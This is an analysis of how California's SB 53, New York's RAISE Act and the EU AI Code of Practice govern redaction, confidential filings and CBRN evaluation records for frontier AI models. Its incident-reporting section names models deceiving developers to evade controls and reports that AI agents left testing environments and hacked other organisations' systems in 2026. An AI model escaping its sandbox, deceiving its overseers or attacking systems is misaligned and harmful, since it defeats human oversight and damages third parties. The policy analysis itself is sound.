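The two states require the developer to publish and allow only necessary cuts. Under Measure 10.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by contrast, signatories publish summaries of their Safety and Security Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment's results and of the safety and security measures in place. The Measure does not specify what the summary of a Framework must contain.

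Publication may let outside scientists catch errors that the AI Office misses. The Code's recitals support this argument, because they recognise the importance of engaging academics and civil society and require signatories to interpret every Measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The argument seems stronger for a model close to a weapons threshold, where an error would matter most. A signatory could still argue that publication is rarely necessary, because the AI Office already receives the full report. The signatory is the first to decide whether publication is necessary, and Measure 10.2 does not require it to publish its reasons.

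Signatories make "removals" from these summaries to avoid undermining safety and security measures and to protect "sensitive commercial information". Public safety is not a separate ground. This probably matters little, since a signatory never has to put a hazardous fact about a pathogen into a summary, and publishing one could hardly be necessary to reduce risk. The commercial ground matters more. The Code's glossary does not define it, and it looks wider than the American trade-secret ground. For example, it could well cover an expensive mistake, which is not a trade secret.

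Measure 10.2 does not require signatories to mark a removal, explain it or describe what kind of information is missing. It is stricter than the state laws in one respect, because signatories commit to making removals that keep their safeguards effective, while the state laws only permit them.

A model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one needs no public summary at all. To qualify, it has to meet three conditions:

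- The signatory foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the risk.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The signatory knows of no other difference between the two models, and has no other reasonable ground, that points to a materially higher risk.

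A new flagship model that is better at biology than its predecessors should fail this test. The exemption matters more for smaller and cheaper models, and for many of them it is reasonable, because the public can read about the reference model instead. However, the reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, and the public may have no summary of that model either. Such a model qualifies if the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

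The Code is also unclear about models that are "similarly safe or safer" on some systemic risks but not others. It defines the term separately for each risk. Signatories are excused from six-monthly updates to the Model Report only if the model qualifies for *every* risk they have identified, but Measure 10.2, which covers publication, doesn't state this requirement. A signatory shouldn't be able to skip publication for a model that is worse on biological weapons just because it is no worse on cyberattacks, and the Code would be better if it said so expressly.

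### What earlier versions required

New York's legislature passed a different redaction clause in June 2025, in the bill that the 2026 amendment replaced. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a copy of the bill in an archive of AI laws, defines "appropriate redactions". A developer could cut parts of its published safety protocol to protect public safety, trade secrets, or the privacy of employees and customers, or because state or federal law controlled the information. The public-safety ground applied only "to the extent the developer can reasonably predict such risks", a limit that the final Act does not contain.

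The bigger difference was in who could see the redacted material. The developer had to send the redacted protocol to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Officials could then ask for a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes this as access to the unredacted protocol, which slightly overstates it. The developer also had to keep the unredacted protocol, and records of its tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them, for as long as the model was in use plus five years.

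The final Act replaces these provisions with a requirement, also found in California's law, to explain redactions publicly. The June 2025 bill had no such requirement. The amendment therefore made redactions a little more informative for the public but much harder for officials to check.

California's redaction clause hardly changed in the last months of drafting, but the required contents of the documents it applied to did. The July 2025 text appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. Under that text, a developer had to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail" and say how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. Its transparency report had to contain the results, not summaries, of its risk assessments, including those by outside contractors. The developer also had to disclose any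 limits it had placed on what outside assessors could tell the public or the government.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote a second analysis in September, after the bill's author had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The changes it listed included simpler disclosure requirements, the removal of mandatory outside audits, and a new defence for misleading statements that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith.

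The July analysis also includes a statement from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, which mentions redaction only as a way to protect intellectual property. This suggests that keeping weapons details from attackers was not the main reason for the redaction clause. But one sentence is weak evidence of what legislators intended, and the clause already listed public safety as a ground for redaction.

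The table compares the four American versions.

| Version | What the developer publishes about testing | Must it explain redactions? | Can officials ask for the redacted text? | Ban on misleading the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Procedures in specific detail; full results | Yes | The redaction clause gives no such right | Misleading statements |
| SB 53, as signed | Its general approach; summaries of results | Yes | The redaction clause gives no such right | Misleading statements, with a good-faith defence |
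| RAISE bill, June 2025 | Procedures in detail; no results | No | Yes, except where federal law forbids it | Knowingly misleading statements and omissions |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Its framework in detail; summaries of results | Yes | The redaction clause gives no such right | Misleading statements, with a good-faith defence |

The EU Code also went through several rounds of drafting. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement that the experts who led the work on the Code's safety chapter published with the final text. They wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but did not discuss Measure 10.2. One likely constraint is the AI Act. The Code cites two provisions of the Act as the legal basis for this part of the chapter, one on technical documentation and one on assessing and reducing systemic risk. Neither is a general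 duty to inform the public, which may be why signatories publish only what is needed to assess and reduce systemic risk.

### Omitting a detail without redacting it

California's change from "results" to "summaries" matters because a summary leaves things out by definition. A developer must explain any redaction and keep the original text, but leaving a detail out of a summary may not count as a redaction, in which case neither duty applies.

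The text mostly supports this reading. The duty to explain begins only when a developer "redacts information in a document", which suggests that the information was originally in the document. The drafting history also supports it. The July version required the report to include the results themselves, so a developer that wanted to hide a result had to redact it. The legislature then replaced the results with summaries but did not change the redaction clause. The September committee analysis adds that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

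One reasonable objection is that developers who can leave anything they like out of a summary have little reason ever to redact a transparency report, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless. But developers would still need the redaction clause for their frameworks, especially in New York, and for longer documents such as system cards, where a blacked-out line may be clearer than a rewritten page.

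The better argument is that a summary must still include the assessment's main result. In the fictional benchmark, readers can understand that result without the names of the four techniques, the experts' comments or the exact prompts, so the developer can leave those out, but it must say that the model passed the threshold for stronger safeguards. If it doesn't, the attorney general could seek a penalty for failure to publish "a compliant document". The law gives little guidance on whether the developer can cut material between these extremes, such as the scores for each group of questions.

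The redaction rules create a bad incentive to publish less. Suppose one developer publishes a 200-page system card with 12 lines blacked out, and another publishes two pages that leave those details out. The first has to explain its 12 redactions and keep the originals for five years. The second has neither obligation, even though it has given the public far less information.

Developers who publish more than the law requires could try to avoid the duty to explain their cuts. A system card can count as a transparency report, but much of its content may be voluntary. The developer could argue that cutting voluntary material needs no permission and so is not a redaction under the Act. That argument is plausible, but accepting it would make the explanations much less useful, because readers could not tell whether the developer had listed all its cuts.

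Removing something from an existing framework is harder to do quietly, because a developer that makes a material change must publish a justification with the new version. Keeping the threshold vague from the start avoids the need for a justification.

### When silence is misleading

Nobody reviews redactions or omissions beforehand, so the main legal check on their honesty comes afterwards. Both states ban frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about how much catastrophic risk their models pose and how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

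The ban applies to statements, so complete silence probably doesn't violate it. But a true statement can mislead by what it leaves out. If a developer writes that its model "passed our biological safety tests" without mentioning that it failed two of the five, the wording may be defensible, but the reader still comes away with a false belief. American courts draw a similar line between half-truths and pure silence in securities fraud cases. The ban on misleading statements very likely covers half-truths, since otherwise the word "misleading" would add almost nothing to "false".

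In New York, a developer could use the drafting history to argue for a narrower ban. AGORA's copy of the June 2025 bill expressly prohibits materially misleading "omissions", but the amended Act does not mention them, so a court might infer that the legislature meant to allow them. The inference is fairly weak, because the amendment replaced the whole article with language mostly taken from California, and nothing in the amendment's findings suggests that anyone made a separate decision about omissions. At most, it supports the conclusion that pure silence is lawful, not that half-truths are.

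The amendment also made the ban stricter. The June 2025 bill covered only developers that knowingly misled the public. Under the final text, the attorney general doesn't have to prove knowledge, and the good-faith defence requires the developer's statement to be reasonable as well as sincere. A developer that honestly but carelessly overstates its model's safety could therefore now be liable.

An information hazard can be part of the circumstances that make a statement reasonable. A developer that writes "some of our safeguards have known weaknesses, which we do not describe here" has withheld the dangerous part without misleading anyone. If it instead writes "our safeguards are effective", and later argues that it could not safely mention the weaknesses, it has a much worse defence, because the hazard gave it a reason to leave out the method of attack but not to claim that the safeguards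 were effective.

The ban also makes the duty to explain redactions more useful. A developer that says it removed a passage for public safety has made a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can compare that statement with the unredacted text, which the developer must keep. If the passage is an embarrassing email about a missed deadline, the explanation was false. A developer that leaves the same material out of a short summary makes no such statement and does not have to keep the text.

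### Four hard cases

The table shows how the three regimes apply to cases where a developer has an obvious reason to withhold something. It covers only what the public sees, and the AI Office receives much more.

| Case | California | New York | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A danger threshold names a sensitive step in making a weapon | The developer may describe the threshold generally, or redact the step and explain why | A general description may not be detailed enough, so redacting and explaining is safer | The summary can leave the step out without explanation |
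| The developer knows of a way past the safeguards and has not fixed it | It may withhold the method, but may not imply that the safeguards have no known gap | Same as California | It should remove the method, and need not explain the removal |
| An outside evaluator thinks the model is more dangerous than the developer does | Disagreement is no ground for redaction, but the summary may not have to mention it | Same as California | The summary may not have to mention it |
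| A result is embarrassing but not dangerous | No ground for redaction, unless it reveals a trade secret; a minor result can stay out of the summary | Same as California | The developer may call it sensitive commercial information |

A developer might set its threshold at the point where a model can guide a novice through a particular laboratory step. Naming the step would reveal to attackers that experts consider it a serious obstacle, so the developer could instead describe it as "a step that specialists regard as a major barrier". This wording is safe and gives readers a rough idea of how demanding the threshold is, but it also lets the developer substitute a harder step without changing the published text. In both states, such a change would probably be a material modification, which the developer must publish and justify. Readers would then see a notice that the hidden threshold had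 changed, with as much of the reason as the developer could safely give, but only if the developer admitted that the change was material.

All three regimes rightly let the developer withhold the method of exploiting an unfixed safeguard failure. Once the failure is fixed, the redaction may no longer be necessary, but neither the state clauses, which apply when the developer publishes the document, nor Measure 10.2 requires the developer to restore the text later. A developer could therefore keep an old and harmless failure secret indefinitely, even though researchers could learn from it. The state laws would be better if they required developers to review their safeguard redactions after a set time.

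**A dissenting evaluator.** The July text would have required the developer to publish the results of a contracted evaluator's assessment and any limits on what the evaluator could disclose. California dropped that requirement in September 2025. The final law instead requires a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which a developer could satisfy by naming the evaluator and the dates. If the developer commissioned the evaluation under its framework, it should count among the assessments whose results the developer must summarise. If the evaluator reached its dissenting conclusion some other way, the developer may not have to mention it.

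The ban on misleading statements helps somewhat. If a developer writes "independent experts tested the model, and we concluded that it is safe to release" when the experts didn't agree, the sentence misleads readers by implying that they did. A developer that only names the evaluator is less likely to violate the ban. The evaluator could correct the record itself if its contract allowed that. The July version of SB 53 would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside assessors from reporting evidence of catastrophic risk to the attorney general or federal authorities, but the legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

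The Code is better for evaluators in this respect. The Model Report must include any available reports from independent external evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow, and in a way that lets evaluators control the publication of their findings. The AI Office should therefore learn of the disagreement, but the public might not, because a "high-level description" of the results can be the developer's view.

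Suppose a developer runs a trial of whether its model helps novices with laboratory work, but recruits too few participants to detect even a large effect. The result is embarrassing, but nobody could use it to build a weapon, and it is hard to see how it could be a trade secret, so the developer has no ground for redacting it in either state. Since the trial was part of the developer's risk assessment, the result belongs in the summary.

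The developer could write that the trial "found no statistically significant uplift". This would be true, but most readers would take it as evidence that the model is safe, when the trial provided almost no evidence either way. The good-faith defence would then depend on what the developer's staff knew and whether a reasonable developer would have mentioned the size of the trial. An internal message calling the trial useless would probably defeat that defence. But the attorney general would first need a reason to look for such a message, and the published sentence would not provide one.

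## What regulators receive in confidence, and what protects it

Text that a developer cuts from a public document may still reach a government office. Most of it does in the EU, because the AI Office receives weapons evaluations almost in full. Cal OES and the DFS office receive far less, and much of that concerns developers' internal use of their models.

### Internal-use summaries in California

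Developers often use a new model internally for weeks or months before they release it, sometimes with its safeguards off. California's SB 53 requires summaries of the catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months by default. A developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing, and doesn't need its approval.

For CBRN weapons, the risk from internal use is mainly that an employee, or an intruder with an employee's login, gets help from an unprotected model. A useful summary would give the number of people with access to that model and describe how good it is at biology. The state could learn of the risk from this summary months before the model's release. However, the developer can omit as much from it as from a public summary.

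Developers file the summaries through a secure online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to personnel with "a specific need to know", but this rule covers only reports related to internal use. No equivalent rule covers reports of incidents involving released models, even though such a report could describe exactly how someone got dangerous help.

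### Incident reports in California

Developers and the public use the same portal to report critical safety incidents. A report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and it must say whether the event involved internal use. Cal OES must review the developers' reports and may review the public's.

Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
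- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last can qualify if no harm has occurred. If a user got expert help with a pathogen but the police arrested him before he released it, the developer would probably have nothing to report.

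In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their testing environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Because of its high bar, SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, called the omission a mistake (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Governor Newsom then ordered state agencies to propose a wider list of reportable incidents (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies' recommendations, announced on 18 November, include wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the Legislature will decide whether any of this becomes law.

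Cal OES could also end up with fewer reports than it gets now. It can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as California's, and developers that follow the federal rule then count as complying with the state one. The federal rule doesn't have to require developers to send anything to California. New York has a similar arrangement but requires developers to send the DFS office a copy of each federal report when they file it.

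### Where California's files can go

Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security when they do so. The sharing clause does not mention internal-use summaries.

A court could read that silence as a ban on sharing the summaries. Suppose a summary reports that an unreleased model performs well on a difficult laboratory task, and nobody at Cal OES can judge whether this matters. Cal OES would have no clear authority to send the summary to federal specialists. It could perhaps bring a specialist in, because the need-to-know rule does not limit "personnel" to its own staff. The Legislature could easily fix this by adding the summaries to the sharing clause, with the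 same duty to consider the risks.

SB 53 exempts the summaries, incident reports and employee reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state documents. The Legislature justified the exemption by finding that these records "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident" if made public. The exemption doesn't bind other governments, so when Cal OES sends an incident report to a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act governs that copy. That law exempts confidential commercial information and classified material, but a federal official decides whether those exemptions apply. The California Legislature also has its own open-records law, which SB 53 doesn't mention.

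From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise public safety or trade secrets. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because there are so few large developers, particularly if an incident has already been in the news. The report doesn't have to cover internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many developers have filed them.

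### What the attorney general can compel

California's attorney general can obtain redacted text under a law older than SB 53. Sections 11180 to 11191 of the Government Code let the head of a state department subpoena documents and witnesses when investigating matters within the department's jurisdiction. The attorney general, who heads the Department of Justice, can use this power before filing a lawsuit. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that such subpoenas are valid if the department has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too vague and the documents are reasonably relevant. The department does not have to prove a violation first.

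The attorney general could therefore demand the redacted text, the full results behind a two-page summary, and the messages in which staff discussed what to leave out. A developer could resist in court, claim legal privilege over some messages, or reply that it destroyed the text after the five-year retention period. The same part of the Government Code makes it a crime for an official to reveal confidential business information obtained this way, except in specified circumstances.

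New York's attorney general can issue similar subpoenas under the state's Executive Law when investigating repeated or persistent illegality. Neither attorney general has to check redactions routinely, so the subpoena power only matters if something prompts an investigation.

### New York's channel

The DFS office will have more control over what it receives than Cal OES does. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, a developer needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. The office could also ask for unredacted frameworks, or a fuller confidential account of each released model, if its rulemaking power extends that far.

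New York's rules on handling the files are looser than California's. The office must take "all reasonable precautions", while Cal OES must take all necessary ones. The office limits access to personnel "authorized to know", which could include anyone whose manager approves. It may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. When it shares them, it "may consider" the risks to public safety and national security, whereas Californian officials must. Being able to share summaries is useful because a financial regulator will need help with biology, but the office should have been required to consider the risks.

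The bill also contains what looks like a drafting mistake in its exemption from the state's Freedom of Information Law. Section 1422(6) exempts incident reports filed under "this section" and reports of internal-use risk assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". But developers file internal-use summaries under section 1422. Section 1421 covers published frameworks and transparency reports and doesn't require anyone to file an internal-use assessment.

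The mistake probably comes from copying California's SB 53, which puts the duty to send internal-use summaries in its transparency section and correctly cites that section in its exemption. New York moved the duty to its reporting section without changing the reference. If the January 2026 wording survived into the law Governor Hochul signed in March, the exemption doesn't literally cover the summaries.

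The summaries are still likely to stay secret, for three reasons. A court would probably treat the reference as an obvious drafting error, since otherwise this part of the exemption would apply to nothing. New York's highest court has accepted that a statute can create an exemption without mentioning the records law if the legislature clearly intended confidentiality. Section 1422 requires a mechanism for developers to file summaries "confidentially". Finally, the records law has general exemptions for trade secrets and for records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. The safety exemption fits an information hazard well, but the office would have to justify it for each passage it withheld.

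A summary may have stronger protection after the DFS office shares it than while it stays in the office. Section 1422(5) exempts "any report" that the office transmits to another government body, and this probably includes summaries, though the same subdivision elsewhere distinguishes "reports" from "summaries". The office can't fix this difference in protection by regulation, because only a statute can create this kind of exemption, so the legislature should change the number.

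New York's annual reports start a year later than California's, on 1 January 2028. They can include "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety", as well as aggregated incidents and recommended changes to the Act. The office could also report, without naming developers, whether the internal-use summaries are getting more or less detailed.

### What the AI Office receives

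Developers that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice send the AI Office two main documents, the first of which is the Safety and Security Framework. A signatory must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The AI Office gets unredacted access within five business days of confirmation, so it can read the developer's danger thresholds before the public can use the model.

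The developer can submit the Model Report as late as the model's release. It must include all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with descriptions of the tests, the scoring, the elicitation and any comparison with humans. It also describes the limitations of the safeguards and explains in detail why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer can redact the report only where national security laws require it. Smaller companies may give less detail.

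The developer can delay the report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. In that case, it has to provide an interim report with its reasons for going ahead with the release and any material changes to the wider risks. The interim report doesn't have to include the test results or samples of the model's answers, so people could use a model for about three weeks before any European official saw the evidence that it was safe. The Code doesn't give the AI Office power to approve releases in any case, so the delay mainly means that officials would discover any bad evidence later.

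For each relevant evaluation, the developer must provide at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs, such as a test question and the model's answer. It must supply "a sufficiently large number" more if the AI Office asks. It must also include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk. Because the samples are random, the developer cannot select the most reassuring examples or those least dangerous to disclose.

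Serious incident reports may be even more sensitive. The initial report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and the final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The final report must explain which outputs led to the harm, which inputs produced them and how anyone got around the safeguards. After an attack with a chemical or biological weapon, the report could amount to instructions with proof that they worked. The Code allows redactions from incident reports only where other EU law requires them.

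Developers that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, haven't promised to send a Model Report. But the AI Act still requires them to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must include a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can also require any provider to hand over existing documentation or any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. If the answer isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer. These powers go much further than the two states' confidential channels, because officials can follow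 up a suspicious result without first suspecting a crime or suing anyone.

### Article 78 and requests for documents

The Code's recitals apply Article 78 of the AI Act to everything signatories send the AI Office. Article 78 requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to keep information confidential to protect trade secrets, investigations, public and national security, and classified information. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

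Article 78 still allows the Commission and national authorities to exchange information and issue warnings. They can also send confidential information to regulators outside the EU that have signed agreements guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. The Commission could in principle share a worrying Model Report with an American regulator, but only if such an agreement existed.

The EU's law on public access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, lets EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, request documents the Commission holds, including ones it received from others. Article 78 doesn't mention this law. The EU's courts generally try to apply two regulations of equal rank so that each remains effective, so the Commission would have to consider its confidentiality duties when handling such a request.

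Under Regulation 1049/2001, the Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, and it doesn't have to weigh this against the public's interest in knowing. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The security exception clearly covers the correct answer to a question about weaponising a pathogen, but not the number of questions in the test, so the developer would have to rely on commercial harm to keep that number secret.

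When the exceptions cover only part of a document, the Commission must consider releasing the rest. A journalist could therefore ask for a Model Report and receive the harmless parts, although the Commission might argue that the whole file is presumptively confidential while it is supervising the developer. EU courts have accepted general presumptions like this for some other kinds of files, including those in merger and cartel cases.

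### The same benchmark in three offices

The table shows what each office would hold if the developer did only what the rules require. It uses the earlier fictional benchmark of 100 questions, in which the model was nearly perfect on one of the four techniques.

| Part of the benchmark | Cal OES | DFS office, from January 2027 | AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall scores | Only if an internal-use summary mentions them | Same as Cal OES | Yes |
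| Scores for each named technique | Probably not | Probably not, unless a new rule requires them | Yes, if relevant to understanding the risk |
| Elicitation method | Probably not | Probably not, unless a new rule requires it | A description |
| Questions and the model's answers | No | No | At least five random pairs, and more on request |
| Ways past the safeguards | Only after a reportable incident, and then briefly | Same as Cal OES | The safeguards' limitations, and full details after a serious incident |
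| An outside evaluator's report | No | No | Yes, as far as confidentiality duties allow |

Five samples are useful but reveal only a limited amount. The probability that none of the five comes from the technique at which the model excels is (75 × 74 × 73 × 72 × 71) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or about 23%. With ten samples, it falls to about 5%. If the answer key also has ten wrong entries, a reviewer who would recognise one has only a 42% chance of seeing any in five samples, and needs 25 samples for a 95% chance. The AI Office should therefore ask for more than five samples whenever a result is close to a danger threshold.

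More samples also mean more hazardous text. Since the model got 62% of the questions right, five random samples would contain about three correct answers on average, and 25 would contain about 15. Only some of the procedures in this benchmark would be useful for making a weapon, but random selection would probably put a few of them in the file. Reviewers could reduce the hazard by reading the extra samples on the developer's system and keeping only their notes.

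### Employees as a source

An employee can tell a regulator things that no required document contains. In California, the strongest protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a biologist who runs weapons evaluations but not an engineer who happens to see the results. The engineer can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when reporting a violation.

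A protected employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem, but Cal OES is not a listed recipient. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. An employee who knows that a passage marked "removed for public safety" describes a missed deadline could report it on the second ground. The attorney general would then have a reason to subpoena the original.

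An employee who alleges retaliation must first show that the report was a contributing factor in the developer's action. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for other, legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an internal process for anonymous reports, give the employee monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those the employee accuses.

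SB 53 exempts employee reports from public-records requests but gives no instructions on how to hand over hazardous material. The need-to-know rule doesn't expressly cover these reports. An employee can usually avoid sending hazardous text by identifying the document and explaining what is wrong with it. The attorney general can then obtain the text under controlled conditions.

The RAISE Act has no section on employee disclosures, so New York employees rely on the state's general labour law. It protects people who report a violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but usually requires them to try to tell their employer first. The EU Code mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a "healthy risk culture". The EU's whistleblower directive gives firmer protection, and the AI Act extends it to reports of violations of the Act. The AI Office opened an online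 tool for such reports in November 2025.

### Who will read the files

These channels are useful only if someone at each office understands CBRN evaluations, and there is little public evidence that the American offices have such people. Cal OES plans for emergencies, including spills and releases of hazardous materials, and its AI portal belongs to its cybersecurity unit. Expertise in those areas doesn't enable an official to judge whether a model's advice would fix a failed laboratory procedure. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) put the proposed Cal OES budget for 2026–27 at $3 billion and 1,914 positions, with most of the money going to grants and disaster funding. Cal OES's page on the Act gives no figures for the staff who handle AI reports or for the number of filings.

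Cal OES has hired at least one person who knows the subject. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists one of its co-writers, Michael Chen, as now working there. Another co-writer has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Regulators and developers are recruiting from the same small group of people, and developers can usually pay more. The report also identifies how to sort incident information as one of the choices California faces at the start of implementation.

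California's Department of Justice has published clearer plans. According to a legislative analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the department expected to need eight staff at about $2 million a year. These would be attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in its Consumer Protection Section, plus outside consultants. GovTech's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reports that the department later sought $4.3 million in one-time and ongoing funding, including around $250,000 a year for consulting. The consulting money might pay for one senior scientist full time, or several for a few weeks each. That is probably enough for an occasional investigation, but not for regular checks of every developer's weapons evaluations.

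New York's office will have steadier funding, because large developers must pay proportionate shares of its operating costs. Its parent, the Department of Financial Services, regulates banks and insurers and has enforced cybersecurity rules on them since 2017, so it should know how to protect a confidential file. The department has no comparable experience with weapons science, though the research centre at Binghamton University may help. The office hasn't had to read an internal-use summary yet.

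The AI Office has the most technical material to read and probably the most relevant expertise. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, although most of them work on things other than dangerous capabilities. That year the Commission also invited bids for outside technical help with AI safety, including a contract on CBRN risks. Contractors can supply knowledge that the office lacks, but they increase the number of people who see hazardous details, and some may also work for the developers.

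### The risk of a central file

A regulator's file creates a new hazard. Each developer already holds its own test questions, answers and records of safeguard failures, but the AI Office could hold such material from all the main developers in one place. Someone who stole it could compare models, find the one that is best at a given task, and read about the limits of its safeguards.

Suppose each of ten developers has a 1% chance per year of having its evaluation files stolen, and the AI Office, which holds copies of all ten developers' files, has the same chance of having its copies stolen. If the thefts are independent, the central copies raise the chance that a given developer's files are stolen from 1% to just under 2%, and the chance that all ten developers' files are stolen in the same year from practically zero to about 1%. The percentages are invented, but a central file will always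 increase the risk of one very large loss more than it increases the risk to any single developer.

Such files are sometimes stolen or accidentally exposed. In January 2024, an intruder got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a US government system in which chemical plants reported their dangerous substances and security weaknesses. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran it, found no evidence that the intruder had taken data, but warned that the intruder might have had access to the plants' reports. In 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and obtained documents that companies had submitted about Covid-19 vaccines, and some of these documents later appeared online. In 2022, California's Department of Justice accidentally exposed the personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns.

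For weapons details, publication is worse than spying. A foreign intelligence service that could break into the AI Office could probably also break into a developer. The small groups with the most to gain from the details are unlikely to get past a government's defences, so they would benefit most if someone else stole the file and posted it, or if an official mistakenly put it on a publicly accessible server.

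Cal OES and the DFS office avoid most of this danger by receiving very little, but that also limits what they can check. The AI Office could lower the risk and keep its ability to check. The Code requires signatories to provide "access" to a Model Report through a link or a secure channel that the AI Office specifies, so the most hazardous samples don't have to be stored on the Commission's servers. The developer could keep them on its own secure system while the AI Office kept a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files. If anyone altered the files, the code would no longer match. This wouldn't stop a developer from deleting them, so the AI Office would also need a binding promise to preserve them. It could store the rest of the report, including scores and test conditions, in the ordinary way.

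## Secrecy that developers cannot waive

The law forbids developers to share some details with the AI Office, even over a secure link. Most of the grounds for redaction in California and New York let the developer choose whether to redact, so it may publish its own trade secrets. It has no such choice about classified information or exports that need a licence. Only the government can lift those restrictions, and a developer that ignores them risks criminal charges.

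Under American law, nuclear weapons information can be secret even if the government had nothing to do with producing it. Chemical and biological weapons information falls under ordinary classification, which rests on a presidential order and covers only information that the government owns, controls, produces or commissions. If a company tests its model's knowledge of biology with its own staff and questions, the results are therefore not classified, however alarming they are. If it borrows questions from a government laboratory, part of its assessment record may be classified.

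### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued the Manhattan Project's strict controls and named the protected information "Restricted Data", according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system. The 1954 Act that replaced it defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Data leave the category only when the government removes them.

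The phrase "all data" in the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data has no exception for private work, so lawyers call such information "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the doctrine applies as soon as the information is created, whoever creates it. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Sharing Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or has reason to believe the data will be used to do either. The Act also lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

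Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's instructions for building a nuclear weapon could be Restricted Data even if the model assembled them from public sources. The same reasoning would apply to the records of a nuclear weapons evaluation. A developer's staff without security clearances could ask a model hard questions about bomb design and produce a document that they may not lawfully send to anyone. They might not know about the restriction, because some of the government's guides to what counts as Restricted Data are classified. This gives a developer a reason to avoid testing the most worrying nuclear questions on its own.

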